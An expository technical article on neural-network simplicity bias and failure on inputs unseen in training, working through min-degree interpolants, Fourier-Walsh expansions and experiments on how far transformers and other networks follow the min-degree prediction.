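# Simplicity bias and failure outside the training data: when the function a model prefers is the wrong one

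## What the training data leaves undecided

A machine learning program fits a function to examples, which are inputs paired with correct outputs. It adjusts its internal numbers until its own outputs match, and is then used on inputs that come without answers. Many functions can match the same examples perfectly and still disagree on other inputs. Neural networks tend to learn one that is simple by some measure, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The simple function is often the right one. When it is wrong, the error can go unnoticed throughout training and testing and appear only on a kind of input that the examples didn't cover.

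Two sensors are enough to show the problem. Each reads +1 or −1, and the model must learn the product of the two readings, x1·x2, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The training data never includes the case where both read −1, for example because nobody recorded data while the machine was switched off.

| x1 | x2 | Occurs in training? | x1·x2 (the truth) | x1 + x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
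| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

Both formulas are right on the three rows that occur in training. On the fourth, where both sensors read −1, the correct answer is +1, but the second formula, x1 + x2 − 1, gives −3. This is not a valid output, and taking only its sign gives −1 ("disagree"), which is also wrong. The sign of x1 + x2 − 1 shows whether both sensors read +1, which is the same as whether they agree only as long as they never both read −1. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this task, with thirteen irrelevant bits added, as a test case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. A transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that they trained on it learned a function close to x1 + x2 − 1.

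An *interpolant* is a function that gives the right output on every training input, whatever it does elsewhere. Both formulas are interpolants, and so is any function that matches the first three rows and gives some other number in the fourth. The *training support* is the set of inputs that could have appeared in training, here three of the four rows. For continuous inputs such as temperatures, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the support as the set of points for which every neighbourhood has positive probability. The *unseen region* is the set of inputs that can occur in use but lie outside the training support, here only (−1, −1). A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs that come up in training and those that come up in use.

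The definition of training support uses the word "could" because a row may be missing from a training set by chance, in which case more examples will eventually include it. The fourth row, however, is missing because the process that produces the examples never generates it.

### Reweighted inputs and new inputs

Suppose that in training both sensors read +1 in 80% of cases and each kind of disagreement makes up 10%, but in use the proportions are 20%, 40% and 40%. Every interpolant is still right every time. The change can increase the error rate only of a model that makes errors inside the training support. For example, a model that fails only on (+1, −1) goes from 10% errors to 40%. A standard remedy is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes as reweighting each training example so that the training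 distribution matches the one in use. The weight is the input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, so each example of (+1, −1) would count four times.

If both sensors read −1 in 5% of the cases in use, the weight for that input would be 5% divided by zero, and the training data has no example to apply it to. Although nothing distinguished the two formulas before, the product formula still makes no errors, while the sum formula is wrong 5% of the time.

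The usual term for both cases is covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to outputs stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes it from label shift, where the frequencies of the outputs change, and from concept shift, where the rule itself changes. Theorists have often ruled out new inputs by assumption. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and Xia's work, mentions two such assumptions, "positivity" in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. Each requires, in effect, that whatever can occur in use could also have occurred in training.

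Outside toy problems, it is hard to tell by eye which kind of shift a model faces. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests for models that predict properties of materials. Each test left a whole group out of training, such as every material containing a given chemical element. Most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, even though they look like new inputs. On one large database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the left-out elements, and a much simpler method built from decision trees did so for 68%. The tests with poor scores, including those for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, consisted mainly of materials outside the well-covered regions. On those tests, a larger training set or longer training improved the scores little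 or made them worse.

Coverage also depends on how the input is represented. The models that did well in these tests represent each element by properties such as electronegativity, which lets them relate a left-out element to those in the training data. A language model that received each element as a separate text symbol did worst on most of the left-out elements, despite scoring well on ordinary test data.

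### Why more examples do not settle it

Zhao gives a short proof that training data alone cannot determine the correct answer in the unseen region. Two possible worlds can agree on the training support and have opposite correct answers outside it. Both produce the same training examples with the same frequencies, so a learner that receives only those examples must return the same function in both worlds, and that function is wrong in at least one of them. In the sensor example, the correct rule is "the sensors agree" in one world and "both read +1" in the other. A million more readings would not help, because they would all be of the three kinds already seen, which fit both rules. Flipping a coin for the unseen fourth row does no better overall, since any gain in one world is offset by a loss in the other.

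Held-out tests, which score the finished model on examples set aside before training, have the same weakness. If those examples come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same three rows, and a perfect score shows only that the model is right on those. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates this with a method for training several models that score similarly on familiar data but behave differently outside it. It concludes that scores on familiar data are not a reliable way to select a model for new conditions. It also warns that a good score on one set of new inputs may be an accident when nothing in training determined the behaviour, and the same model could still fail unexpectedly.

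Chen and Xia meet the same problem with error bounds, which limit a model's error in use to its error in training plus some measure of how much has changed. Part of that measure compares the correct outputs in training with the correct outputs in use, averaged over the inputs in use. Outside the training support, "the correct output in training" has no definite value, so the average can take any value and no sample can estimate it. Chen and Xia instead pair each input in use with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare outputs across the pairs. This gives a well-defined number, but computing it takes labelled examples from the conditions of use, which people worried about an unseen region usually lack. Guessing from the neighbours would not help with the sensors either, because the two training inputs closest to (−1, −1), each one flip away, both have the output −1.

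More data of the same kind can still change which function a learner picks among those that fit the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) models learning as a search for the shortest joint description of the data and the rule behind it, and derives that the features a learner relies on depend on how much training data it has. A larger training set may therefore change behaviour in the unseen region even if it contains no information about that region.

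Some preference among the functions that fit the examples is therefore unavoidable. A model that runs on (−1, −1) will output some number, and the examples do not determine which. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs, and trained on 64 of them. That leaves 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, ways to fill in the rest. A learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

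### Where the preference comes from

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to settle on functions that are simple by some measure. The measure might be the length of the function's shortest description, how abruptly its output changes, the size of the network's weights or, for functions of bits, the degree, which is the number of variables in the largest product in the formula. The bias comes from the network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the weights and any earlier training, usually without anyone having designed it.

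The architecture favors simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues filled networks with random weights and recorded which function of seven bits each one computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of its compressed description. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that traces much of this bias to the ReLU, a standard component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Letting that component adapt to the task barely changed accuracy on image classification but clearly improved it on tabular data and on tasks with numerical outputs, where the better networks tended to compute more complex functions.

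*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that the choice of optimiser can decide which function a model learns. The task is to map four symbols to four output vectors. There are seven input sources, each with its own encoding of the symbols, and seven output channels. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. Stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples, learned one shared mapping and also produced the correct outputs on the other 35 combinations. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the newer optimiser Muon, also fitted the 14 perfectly, but it memorised them and did poorly on the rest.

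Simplicity bias helped in that experiment, but it can also hurt. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, on artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam produced a curved one that was closer to the best possible and also more accurate under certain distribution shifts.

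Most large models learn from broad data before being fine-tuned on a narrower task, and this earlier training can affect which function fine-tuning selects. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect exactly for diagonal linear networks, which are linear models where each input has its own coefficient, built from products of weights. Among the functions that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, fine-tuning selects the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on each coefficient depends on how large that coefficient became in the first stage. Inputs that mattered in the first stage therefore carry a smaller penalty, except under some initial settings. As a result, two networks fine-tuned on identical data can end up with different functions because their earlier training data differed.

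### For and against Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The case for it in deep learning starts from a puzzle, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. The same networks could therefore have simply memorised the real labels, yet when trained on those labels they do well on new images. Since the limits of what the networks can express do not explain this, a natural explanation is that they favour some functions that fit the training data exactly over others.

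Mingard and colleagues tested that idea by weakening the simplicity bias, which they did in one type of network by widening the spread of the initial random weights. These networks still fitted all 64 training inputs, but when the target was simple they made clearly more mistakes on the other 64. On very complex targets, networks with the weaker and stronger bias both did badly. The bias has to be strong because the number of functions with a description of length K grows like 2^K. Unless the probability of each one shrinks at about the same rate, the complicated functions together outweigh the simple ones.

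This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps explain why large networks generalise at all, but a much weaker reason to trust a particular network. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical learning theory's theorem about simplicity concerns the whole class of functions a learner can return. If that class has limited capacity, meaning roughly a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels, then training error is a good guide to error on new data. A class can meet this condition even if every function in it is complicated. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of the single function that training produces. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and write that in these accounts "it is the name 'simplicity' that does the work" a theorem used to do. The nearest candidates for such a theorem are bounds based on how far a trained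 network can be compressed, which are informative only with a suitable assumption about the problem.

They consider several ways to fill the gap and endorse none. The world may be simple, or people may collect and arrange data in ways that introduce simple patterns. Or simplicity may suit only some domains, as the results of Teney and colleagues suggest.

The problem in the unseen region is worse than this debate suggests, because the classical theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. The fourth row has probability zero under that distribution, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still give −3. The seven-bit experiments have a similar limit, since their test inputs are ones that happened to be left out of the training sample. They show that a simplicity bias fills gaps *inside* the training support well when the target is simple.

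*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* raises a more practical objection. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, and engineers have worked on them for decades, so they probably have no trivial solution. A simple system that seems to succeed, even on held-out data, is therefore most likely relying on a superficial cue that will fail elsewhere. This argument rests on plausibility, and it does not help with the sensors, where the right answer is simple.

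Which function counts as simplest depends on how functions are described. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), any predictor can be described as having some simplicity bias, given a suitable measure of description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise stress that a hypothesis can be short in one encoding and long in another. For example, x1 + x2 − 1 is simpler than x1·x2 if simplicity means lower degree, but not if it means fewer symbols. Degree also depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose the hardware reports x1 together with a signal z that is +1 when the sensors agree and −1 when they do not. The information is the same, but the true function is now just z, and the sum formula becomes x1 + x1·z − 1, since x2 equals x1·z. A learner that always takes the interpolant of lowest degree therefore gets the fourth row wrong when its inputs are x1 and x2, and right when they are x1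 and z.

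## How to list the functions that fit and find the simplest

For inputs made of bits, Abbe and colleagues give a procedure for finding the lowest-degree interpolant, meaning the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. The procedure starts with any one interpolant, written as a sum of products of bits. It then finds polynomials that equal zero on the whole training support. Adding multiples of these to the first interpolant gives all the others. Finally, it chooses the multiples that leave the least weight on products of many bits. Several kinds of network learn the resulting function or one close to it, so the procedure can also be used to predict what trained models learn.

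### Writing a function as a sum of products

Any function of bits that are +1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of different bits, each multiplied by a number (its coefficient). This sum is the function's Fourier-Walsh expansion. The products include single bits and the constant 1, which is the product of no bits. Squares never appear because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. Two bits give four products (1, x1, x2 and x1·x2), and n bits give 2^n.

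In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) builds the expansion from the function's table of inputs and outputs. Each row has a polynomial that equals 1 on that row and 0 on all others. For the row where both sensors read −1, it is (1 − x1)/2 · (1 − x2)/2. Multiplying each row's polynomial by the row's output and adding the results gives the formula. A counting argument shows that this formula is unique. A function of n bits is a list of 2^n outputs, and the 2^n products of inputs are enough to build every such list, so no product can be built from the others.

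You can also compute a single coefficient directly by multiplying the function's output by the corresponding product of inputs and averaging over all possible inputs. For example, the function might be a majority vote among three voters, each voting +1 or −1. Voter 1 is on the winning side in six of the eight possible combinations of votes and on the losing side in two, so the coefficient of x1 is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. By symmetry, x2 and x3 have the same coefficient. The outcome equals x1·x2·x3 only in the two unanimous combinations, so that product's coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The constant term and the products of two votes have coefficients of zero, so the whole expansion is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3)/2.

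### Listing every interpolant

A vanishing polynomial is one that equals zero on every input in the training support. For the two sensors, (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is an example. It equals zero whenever either sensor reads +1, and 4 when both read −1. Adding any multiple of a vanishing polynomial to an interpolant leaves its values on the training support unchanged, so the result is another interpolant. Conversely, any two interpolants agree throughout the training support, so their difference is a vanishing polynomial. Adding each vanishing polynomial in turn to one interpolant therefore gives the complete list.

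The starting interpolant doesn't have to be the true function. Knowing the correct training outputs and which inputs can never occur in training is enough to find the simplest interpolant. Only calculating the error requires the correct outputs for those unseen inputs.

Many gaps in training data have a short description of this kind:

| What holds throughout training | Vanishing polynomial | What it allows one to replace |
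|---|---|---|
| x1 is always +1 | 1 − x1 | x1 by 1 |
| x1 and x2 are never both −1 | (1 − x1)(1 − x2) | x1·x2 by x1 + x2 − 1 |
| x1 and x2 are always equal | x1 − x2 | x1 by x2, or the reverse |
| x0·x1·x2 is always +1 | 1 − x0·x1·x2 | x0·x1 by x2, x1·x2 by x0, x2·x0 by x1 |

If a single pattern of some bits is missing from the training data, the vanishing polynomial is a product with one factor for each of those bits. The factor is (1 − x) if the bit is −1 in the missing pattern and (1 + x) if it is +1. If several patterns are missing, one such product for each is enough. The multiples of these products can also involve the remaining bits. Together, they have as many free coefficients as there are unseen inputs, because an interpolant can take any value on each unseen input.

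### Choosing the simplest

Degree, the size of the largest product, is too coarse to pick out one interpolant, so Abbe and colleagues use the *degree profile*, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients for each product size, from the largest down. The majority of three has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) because it has one product of three votes with coefficient −1/2, no products of two, three single votes with coefficient 1/2, and no constant. Two profiles are compared at the first entry where they differ, and the one with the smaller entry is lower. For example, x1 + x2 − 1 has the profile (0, 2, 1), which is lower than the profile of x1·x2, (1, 0, 0), even though its squared coefficients add up to three times as much.

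The *min-degree interpolant* is the interpolant with the lowest degree profile. The squared coefficients in the profile matter when two bits always agree in training. Suppose the true function is x1, and x2 always equals x1 in training. Then x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 all fit the training data and have degree 1, but their squared coefficients sum to 1, 1 and 1/2. The min-degree interpolant is therefore the average of the two bits, which is 0 when they disagree in use.

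Only one interpolant can have the lowest profile. Suppose two different interpolants shared it. Their average would also fit the training data. If a product has coefficient a in one and b in the other, its squared coefficient in the average is (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4, which is smaller than the average of the two squares unless a equals b. At the largest product size where the two functions differ, the average therefore has less weight than either of them, and it matches both on all larger products. Its profile would then be lower than the lowest one, a contradiction.

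To find this interpolant, one can write each entry of the profile in terms of the free numbers in the multiples. Each entry is a sum of squares, so one can minimise the first, then the second without raising the first, and so on down the list. Abbe and colleagues prove that when only one pattern is missing, it is enough to replace the full product of the bits in that pattern wherever it appears, as in the second row of the table.

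### Two sensors

Multiplying (1 − x1)(1 − x2) by x1 only changes its sign, because x1 is −1 wherever the polynomial is not zero. The same goes for x2. So every multiple that uses only these two bits is a constant c times the polynomial, and the interpolants are

x1·x2 + c(1 − x1)(1 − x2) = (1 + c)·x1·x2 − c·x1 − c·x2 + c.

The weight on the product of two bits is (1 + c)², which is zero only at c = −1, where the function is x1 + x2 − 1.

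| c | Interpolant | Degree profile | Output when both read −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1·x2 (the truth) | (1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| −1/2 | (x1·x2 + x1 + x2 − 1)/2 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | −1 |
| −1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | (0, 2, 1) | −3 |

The output of −3 follows from the rule for coefficients. If t is the output on the missing row, the coefficient of x1·x2 is (3 + t)/4, since the other three rows each contribute 1. This is zero only when t = −3. The squared error on the missing row is then (−3 − 1)² = 16.

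The simplest function is still wrong if we allow only functions whose outputs are always +1 or −1. Only the first two interpolants in the table meet that condition, and the second, the rule "both sensors read +1", has a lower profile than the true function.

Irrelevant bits do not change the result. With a third bit, c could vary with x3, for example as c = −1 + a·x3, but this would put a weight of a² on x1·x2·x3 and raise the profile.

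### Three voters

Now let voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The vanishing polynomial is the same as before, but voter 3 matters too, so the multiple has the form a + b·x3. The interpolants are

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3)/2 + (a + b·x3)(1 − x1)(1 − x2).

The coefficient of x1·x2·x3 is b − 1/2, so the first step sets b = 1/2. The products of two votes then have coefficients a, −1/2 and −1/2, and the second step sets a = 0. The min-degree interpolant is

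(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)/2.

This is right on all six votes in the training support. If voters 1 and 2 both vote +1, it gives +1, and if they split, it gives the vote of voter 3. On the two unseen votes it reduces to 2·x3 − 1:

| Voter 3 | True majority | Min-degree interpolant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

The mean squared error is 4. The sign of the output follows voter 3, although voters 1 and 2 have already settled the outcome, so the predicted winner is wrong in one of the two cases. A check for impossible outputs would make matters worse, because it would flag −3, which has the right sign, and pass +1, which is a possible output but the wrong one.

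The training data is enough to get these votes right if one also knows that reversing every vote reverses the majority. The unseen vote (−1, −1, +1) is the reverse of (+1, +1, −1), which occurs in training with the outcome +1, so its outcome must be −1. The min-degree interpolant violates this symmetry because it gives +1 for both. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model with the symmetry built in could handle gaps of this kind.

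### A bit that never changes

If x1 is always +1 in training, the vanishing polynomial is 1 − x1. We can then move the whole coefficient of any product containing x1 to the same product without x1, which has one fewer factor. Doing this for every such product is the same as setting x1 = 1 in the formula, so the min-degree interpolant does not depend on x1. For x1·x2 + x1·x3·x4, the result is x2 + x3·x4. Abbe and colleagues use this example to show why degree is too coarse a measure. The function x1·x2 + x3·x4 also fits and has degree 2, but it uses x1·x2 where x2 alone would be enough.

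On an unseen input, the interpolant gives the output that would be correct if x1 were +1, so its error is the change in the true output when x1 flips. The *influence* of a bit is a quarter of the mean squared change in output when that bit flips, so the mean squared error in the unseen region is four times the influence of x1. A bit's influence also equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all products containing that bit, an identity that *Detection of L∞ Geometry in Random Geometric Graphs* (2023) states for functions with any numerical output. In x1·x2 + x1·x3·x4, both products contain x1 and have coefficient 1, so the influence of x1 is 2 and the mean squared error is 8.

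In the majority vote example, voter 1 might always vote +1 in training. The products containing x1 have coefficients 1/2 and −1/2, so the influence of x1 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the error is 2. Setting x1 = 1 leaves (1 + x2 + x3 − x2·x3)/2, which is +1 unless both other voters vote −1. When voter 1 votes −1, the correct outcome is +1 only if both others vote +1. The two rules therefore disagree whenever voters 2 and 3 split. This happens in half of the unseen votes, each with a squared error of 4, so the average error is 2. Unlike the sensor formula, this formula always gives a possible output, because it gives the correct result for the same votes with voter 1's changed to +1.

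A model can get a frozen bit right if its design ties that bit's effect to something that varies. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the degree profile to building blocks other than products of single bits. Suppose the truth is 4·x1 + 3·x2 and x2 is always +1 in training. With ordinary bits, the min-degree interpolant is 4·x1 + 3, which is off by 6 on every unseen input. But if the model can use only a constant and the mixture u = 0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2, the only function that fits is 5u, which equals the truth. The paper's version of the example also includes a second mixture, 0.6·x1 − 0.8·x2. With both mixtures available, 4·x1 + 3 again has the lowest profile, so the example works only without the second one. The first mixture helps because it weights x1 and x2 in the same 4:3 ratio as the true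 function, and that ratio could not have been learned from the training data.

### An interpolant that is wrong on every unseen input

Abbe and colleagues also consider the function x0·x1 − 1.25·x1·x2 + 1.5·x2·x0, with training limited to inputs where x0·x1·x2 = +1. Four of the eight inputs meet this condition. Multiplying the vanishing polynomial 1 − x0·x1·x2 by 1, x0, x1 and x2 gives four differences, one free number for each unseen input:

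- 1 − x0·x1·x2
- x0 − x1·x2
- x1 − x2·x0
- x2 − x0·x1

Each difference moves weight between a larger product and a smaller one. The true function has no product of three bits, so the first difference isn't needed. Adding −1.25 times the second, 1.5 times the third and 1 times the fourth cancels all the products of two bits and leaves x2 − 1.25·x0 + 1.5·x1.

In the unseen region x0·x1·x2 = −1, so x0·x1 equals −x2 rather than x2, and the other two products change sign in the same way. The interpolant therefore equals minus the truth on every unseen input:

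| (x0, x1, x2) | Truth | Min-degree interpolant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1, +1) | −3.75 | +3.75 | 56.25 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | +1.75 | −1.75 | 12.25 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | +0.75 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | +1.25 | −1.25 | 6.25 |

The mean squared error is 77/4 = 19.25. A model that gave 0 on every unseen input would have an error of 4.8125, a quarter as much. But given the same training data, the true function could just as well have been x2 − 1.25·x0 + 1.5·x1.

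### Why the procedure only works on small problems

The first obstacle is the size of the table. Fifteen bits have 32,768 possible inputs and as many products, which a computer handles easily. Forty bits have about 1.1 trillion. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits and about 10^236 possible inputs. Variables with more than two values need more products, because their squares and higher powers no longer reduce to constants. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, note that a variable with q possible values needs powers up to q − 1. Fifteen variables with three values each require 3^15, or about 14 million, products.

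When nobody can state the gap as a rule, finding the vanishing polynomials is a second difficulty. The standard method is the Buchberger–Möller algorithm, which computes them from a list of points. *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) says the number of operations is roughly the number of variables times the cube of the number of points. For the sensor task with fifteen bits, the training support has 24,576 inputs, so the algorithm would need about 2 × 10^14 operations. With forty bits it would need about 2 × 10^37. *Vector space bases associated to vanishing ideals of points* (Lundqvist, 2008) gives faster ways to do related calculations, but they still start from a list of all the points. Existing software can do such calculations even with some measurement error. For instance, *Groebner Bases for Everyone with CoCoA-5 and CoCoALib* (2016) describes a variant that can detect that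 imprecise points lie close to a circle.

The third problem is that the algorithm needs the training support, but in practice people have only a sample from it. More computing power would not remove this problem. Given 1,000 examples of fifteen bits, the algorithm treats the other 31,768 possible inputs as outside the support, including those missing only by chance. It therefore returns many vanishing polynomials that reflect only which inputs happened to be sampled. Removing these requires knowing how the data were produced.

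Abbe and colleagues also ran the sensor task with forty bits. They could not generate every possible training input, so they drew a sample of 32,768. They could still write down the min-degree interpolant by hand, because they knew that only two bits mattered and which combination of those two was missing from training. The vanishing polynomial is the same for forty bits as for two. To measure what the networks had learned, they estimated the coefficients from a sample of inputs. For a photograph or a paragraph of text, nobody has a comparable list of the relevant variables or of the combinations that training leaves out.

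## How to predict which function a network will learn

Computing the min-degree interpolant requires no training, so it doesn't show whether networks actually learn that function. Abbe and colleagues proved that two simple kinds of model learn it, at least in a limit, and found in experiments that transformers came very close. Other networks learned a mixture of the min-degree interpolant and the true function. The prediction has also failed outright, most clearly on inputs that can take more than two values. Other measures of simplicity do better in some of those cases.

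### Why random features favour low degree

The most general of the proofs concerns random-features models. Such a model is a network with one hidden layer, and training leaves that layer alone. Each hidden unit computes a feature φ(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function (the activation) and the numbers in w and b are random, with variance 1/d for inputs of d bits. Training adjusts only the weights v1, …, vN in

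f(x) = (v1·φ1(x) + … + vN·φN(x)) / √N.

With enough features, many values of v fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts at v = 0 converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares, so the model learns the function that fits the data with the smallest weights.

Low-degree interpolants need smaller weights because low-degree terms are stronger in the features. Each feature is a function of bits, so it can be written as a weighted sum of products of those bits. The distribution of the random weights is symmetric across bits, so all products of k bits have the same squared coefficient on average. The number of such products grows like d^k, but the sum of their squared coefficients does not grow with d, so the average squared coefficient is at most of order d^−k. For a suitable activation, it is also at least of that order.

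The model needs large weights to produce a term that is weak in the features. A coefficient of 1 on a product of k bits takes squared weight of order d^k. With very many features, the squared weights for different products add up, so an interpolant's total squared weight is roughly the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by d^k for a product of k bits. When d is large, the products of the most bits dominate this sum, so the interpolant with the smallest total has the lowest degree profile. Irrelevant bits drop out because averaging an interpolant over them preserves the fit and lowers the total squared weight.

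By the theorem, if the target and the gap involve a fixed number of bits, the learned function converges to the min-degree interpolant as first the number of features and then the number of input bits goes to infinity.

With the two sensors, one can see roughly how fast this happens. Leaving out irrelevant bits, the interpolants from the previous section can be written as

a·x1·x2 + (1 − a)(x1 + x2 − 1).

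The number a is the *leakage*, the share of the original high-degree term that a network keeps even though a lower-degree term would fit. If the strengths were exactly d^−k, the leakage would be the value of a that minimizes a²d² + 2(1 − a)²d + (1 − a)², which is a = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². This is 0.56 for 2 bits, 0.12 for 15 and 0.05 for 40. The real constants depend on the activation, but the predicted trend holds in the random-features models that Abbe and colleagues trained, which leaked a little at 15 bits and less at 40.

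### Linear networks

The other theorems are about linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. They can simplify only by replacing a bit that is always +1 in training with the constant 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that diagonal linear networks with two or more layers do this, with leakage that goes to zero as the initial weights shrink. They prove the same for ordinary two-layer linear networks, provided the second layer starts out larger than the first.

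This happens because the constant in the last layer learns first. Every other weight changes at a rate proportional to the weights in other layers, which are tiny at the start, but the constant isn't slowed in this way. By the time the weights on the frozen bit could grow, the constant has removed most of the error that would have made them grow.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that deeper linear networks behave the same way. In a four-layer network, they tracked how much each layer's constant contributed to the output. The first layer's constant can stand in for the weights on a frozen bit because both receive the same updates. As the initial weights got smaller, the contribution of every constant except the last layer's went to zero.

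### What trained networks learned

The work covered here includes no such theorem for transformers. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, note that the evidence for the min-degree hypothesis was limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. Their theorem bounds a transformer's error on new inputs, and the bound grows with the cube of the target's degree. It assumes that the new inputs come from the training distribution, so it helps explain why low-degree functions are easier to learn but does not cover the unseen region.

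The main experiments used 15 bits, few enough to train on every input in the training support. Abbe and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. They then computed the coefficients of each learned function over all inputs, including the unseen ones. There were three tasks:

- the product of two sensors that never both read −1
- the sum of three products from the previous section, where the min-degree interpolant is wrong on every unseen input
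- the sum of all fifteen products of three neighbouring bits (the last bit counts as a neighbour of the first), with the pattern (−1, −1, −1) missing from the first three bits

The random-features model and an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, both ended up very close to the min-degree interpolant on all three tasks. On the third task, the min-degree interpolant is off by 8 on the missing pattern, which makes up one input in eight, so its mean squared error over all inputs is 64/8 = 8. The transformer's reported error was 8.14 ± 0.9.

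Multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, kept more of the high-degree term. Abbe and colleagues tested one with four hidden layers and a very wide network with a single hidden layer, and both kept a visible share. Increasing the input from 15 to 40 bits did not change that share. The ranking was similar for a majority vote of three bits with 37 irrelevant bits added. Random features matched the min-degree interpolant, the transformer kept a little of the high-degree term, and the four-layer and wide networks kept considerably more. None of the models learned the majority rule, although it is the more symmetric function.

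### What leakage does to the output

When both sensors read −1, a network with leakage a outputs −3 + 4a, where the right answer is +1.

| Leakage a | Output when both read −1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 16 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 |

The sign stays wrong until a passes 0.75, so a network can keep more than half of the true function and still output "disagree" every time. Some leakage can even make the mistake harder to catch, because at a = 0.5 the output is −1, a normal value, instead of the impossible −3.

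The threshold depends on which inputs are missing from training. If the target is x1·x2 and x1 is always +1 in training, the output on unseen inputs is (1 − 2a)·x2 instead of −x2, so its sign becomes correct once a exceeds 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5 for the majority vote when voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training.

A recent retest shows how much this matters. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained a standard transformer on the same three tasks and the majority vote, five times each. If each learned function is a mixture of the truth and the min-degree interpolant, its error is (1 − a)² times the error of the min-degree interpolant, so one can work back to an approximate leakage:

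| Task | Min-degree error | Measured error | Implied leakage | Leakage needed for the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, all inputs | 4 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Majority of three, all inputs | 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Sum of three products, unseen inputs | 19.25 | 14.98 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

On the two sensors, all five runs got every unseen input wrong, even though the error was only about a third of what the min-degree interpolant would give. On the majority vote, accuracy on unseen inputs averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. A network gets half of the unseen votes right below the threshold and all of them right above it, so these figures match what would happen if one run in five had crossed it.

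On the sum of fifteen products, Ma and colleagues' transformer had an average error of 4.00, with large differences between runs, compared with 8.14 in the earlier experiments. Leakage is evidently not fixed by the task or by the use of a transformer. The min-degree interpolant therefore predicts the sign of a transformer's output on bits better than the magnitude.

### Where the prediction fails on bits

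The proof for random features needs an activation that expresses every degree strongly enough, and the ReLU, the most common activation, does not. Products of three, five or seven bits are unusually weak in ReLU features, about as weak as products with one more bit, so a ReLU model does not favor degree 3 over degree 4. Abbe and colleagues tested this on x0·x1·x2 + x0·x3·x4·x5, with x0 always +1 in training. The model replaced the first product with x1·x2, as predicted, but it replaced the second with a sum of x3·x4·x5 and x0·x3·x4·x5 with equal coefficients. When x0 is −1 outside the training data, those two terms cancel and only x1·x2 remains. With the activation (1 + z)^6, the model learned the min-degree interpolant.

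Large learning rates also weaken the bias. In a multilayer perceptron trained on the two sensors, leakage rose with the learning rate until training broke down at rates above 0.2. But leakage stayed below 0.5 at every rate where training worked, so the network never got the sign right.

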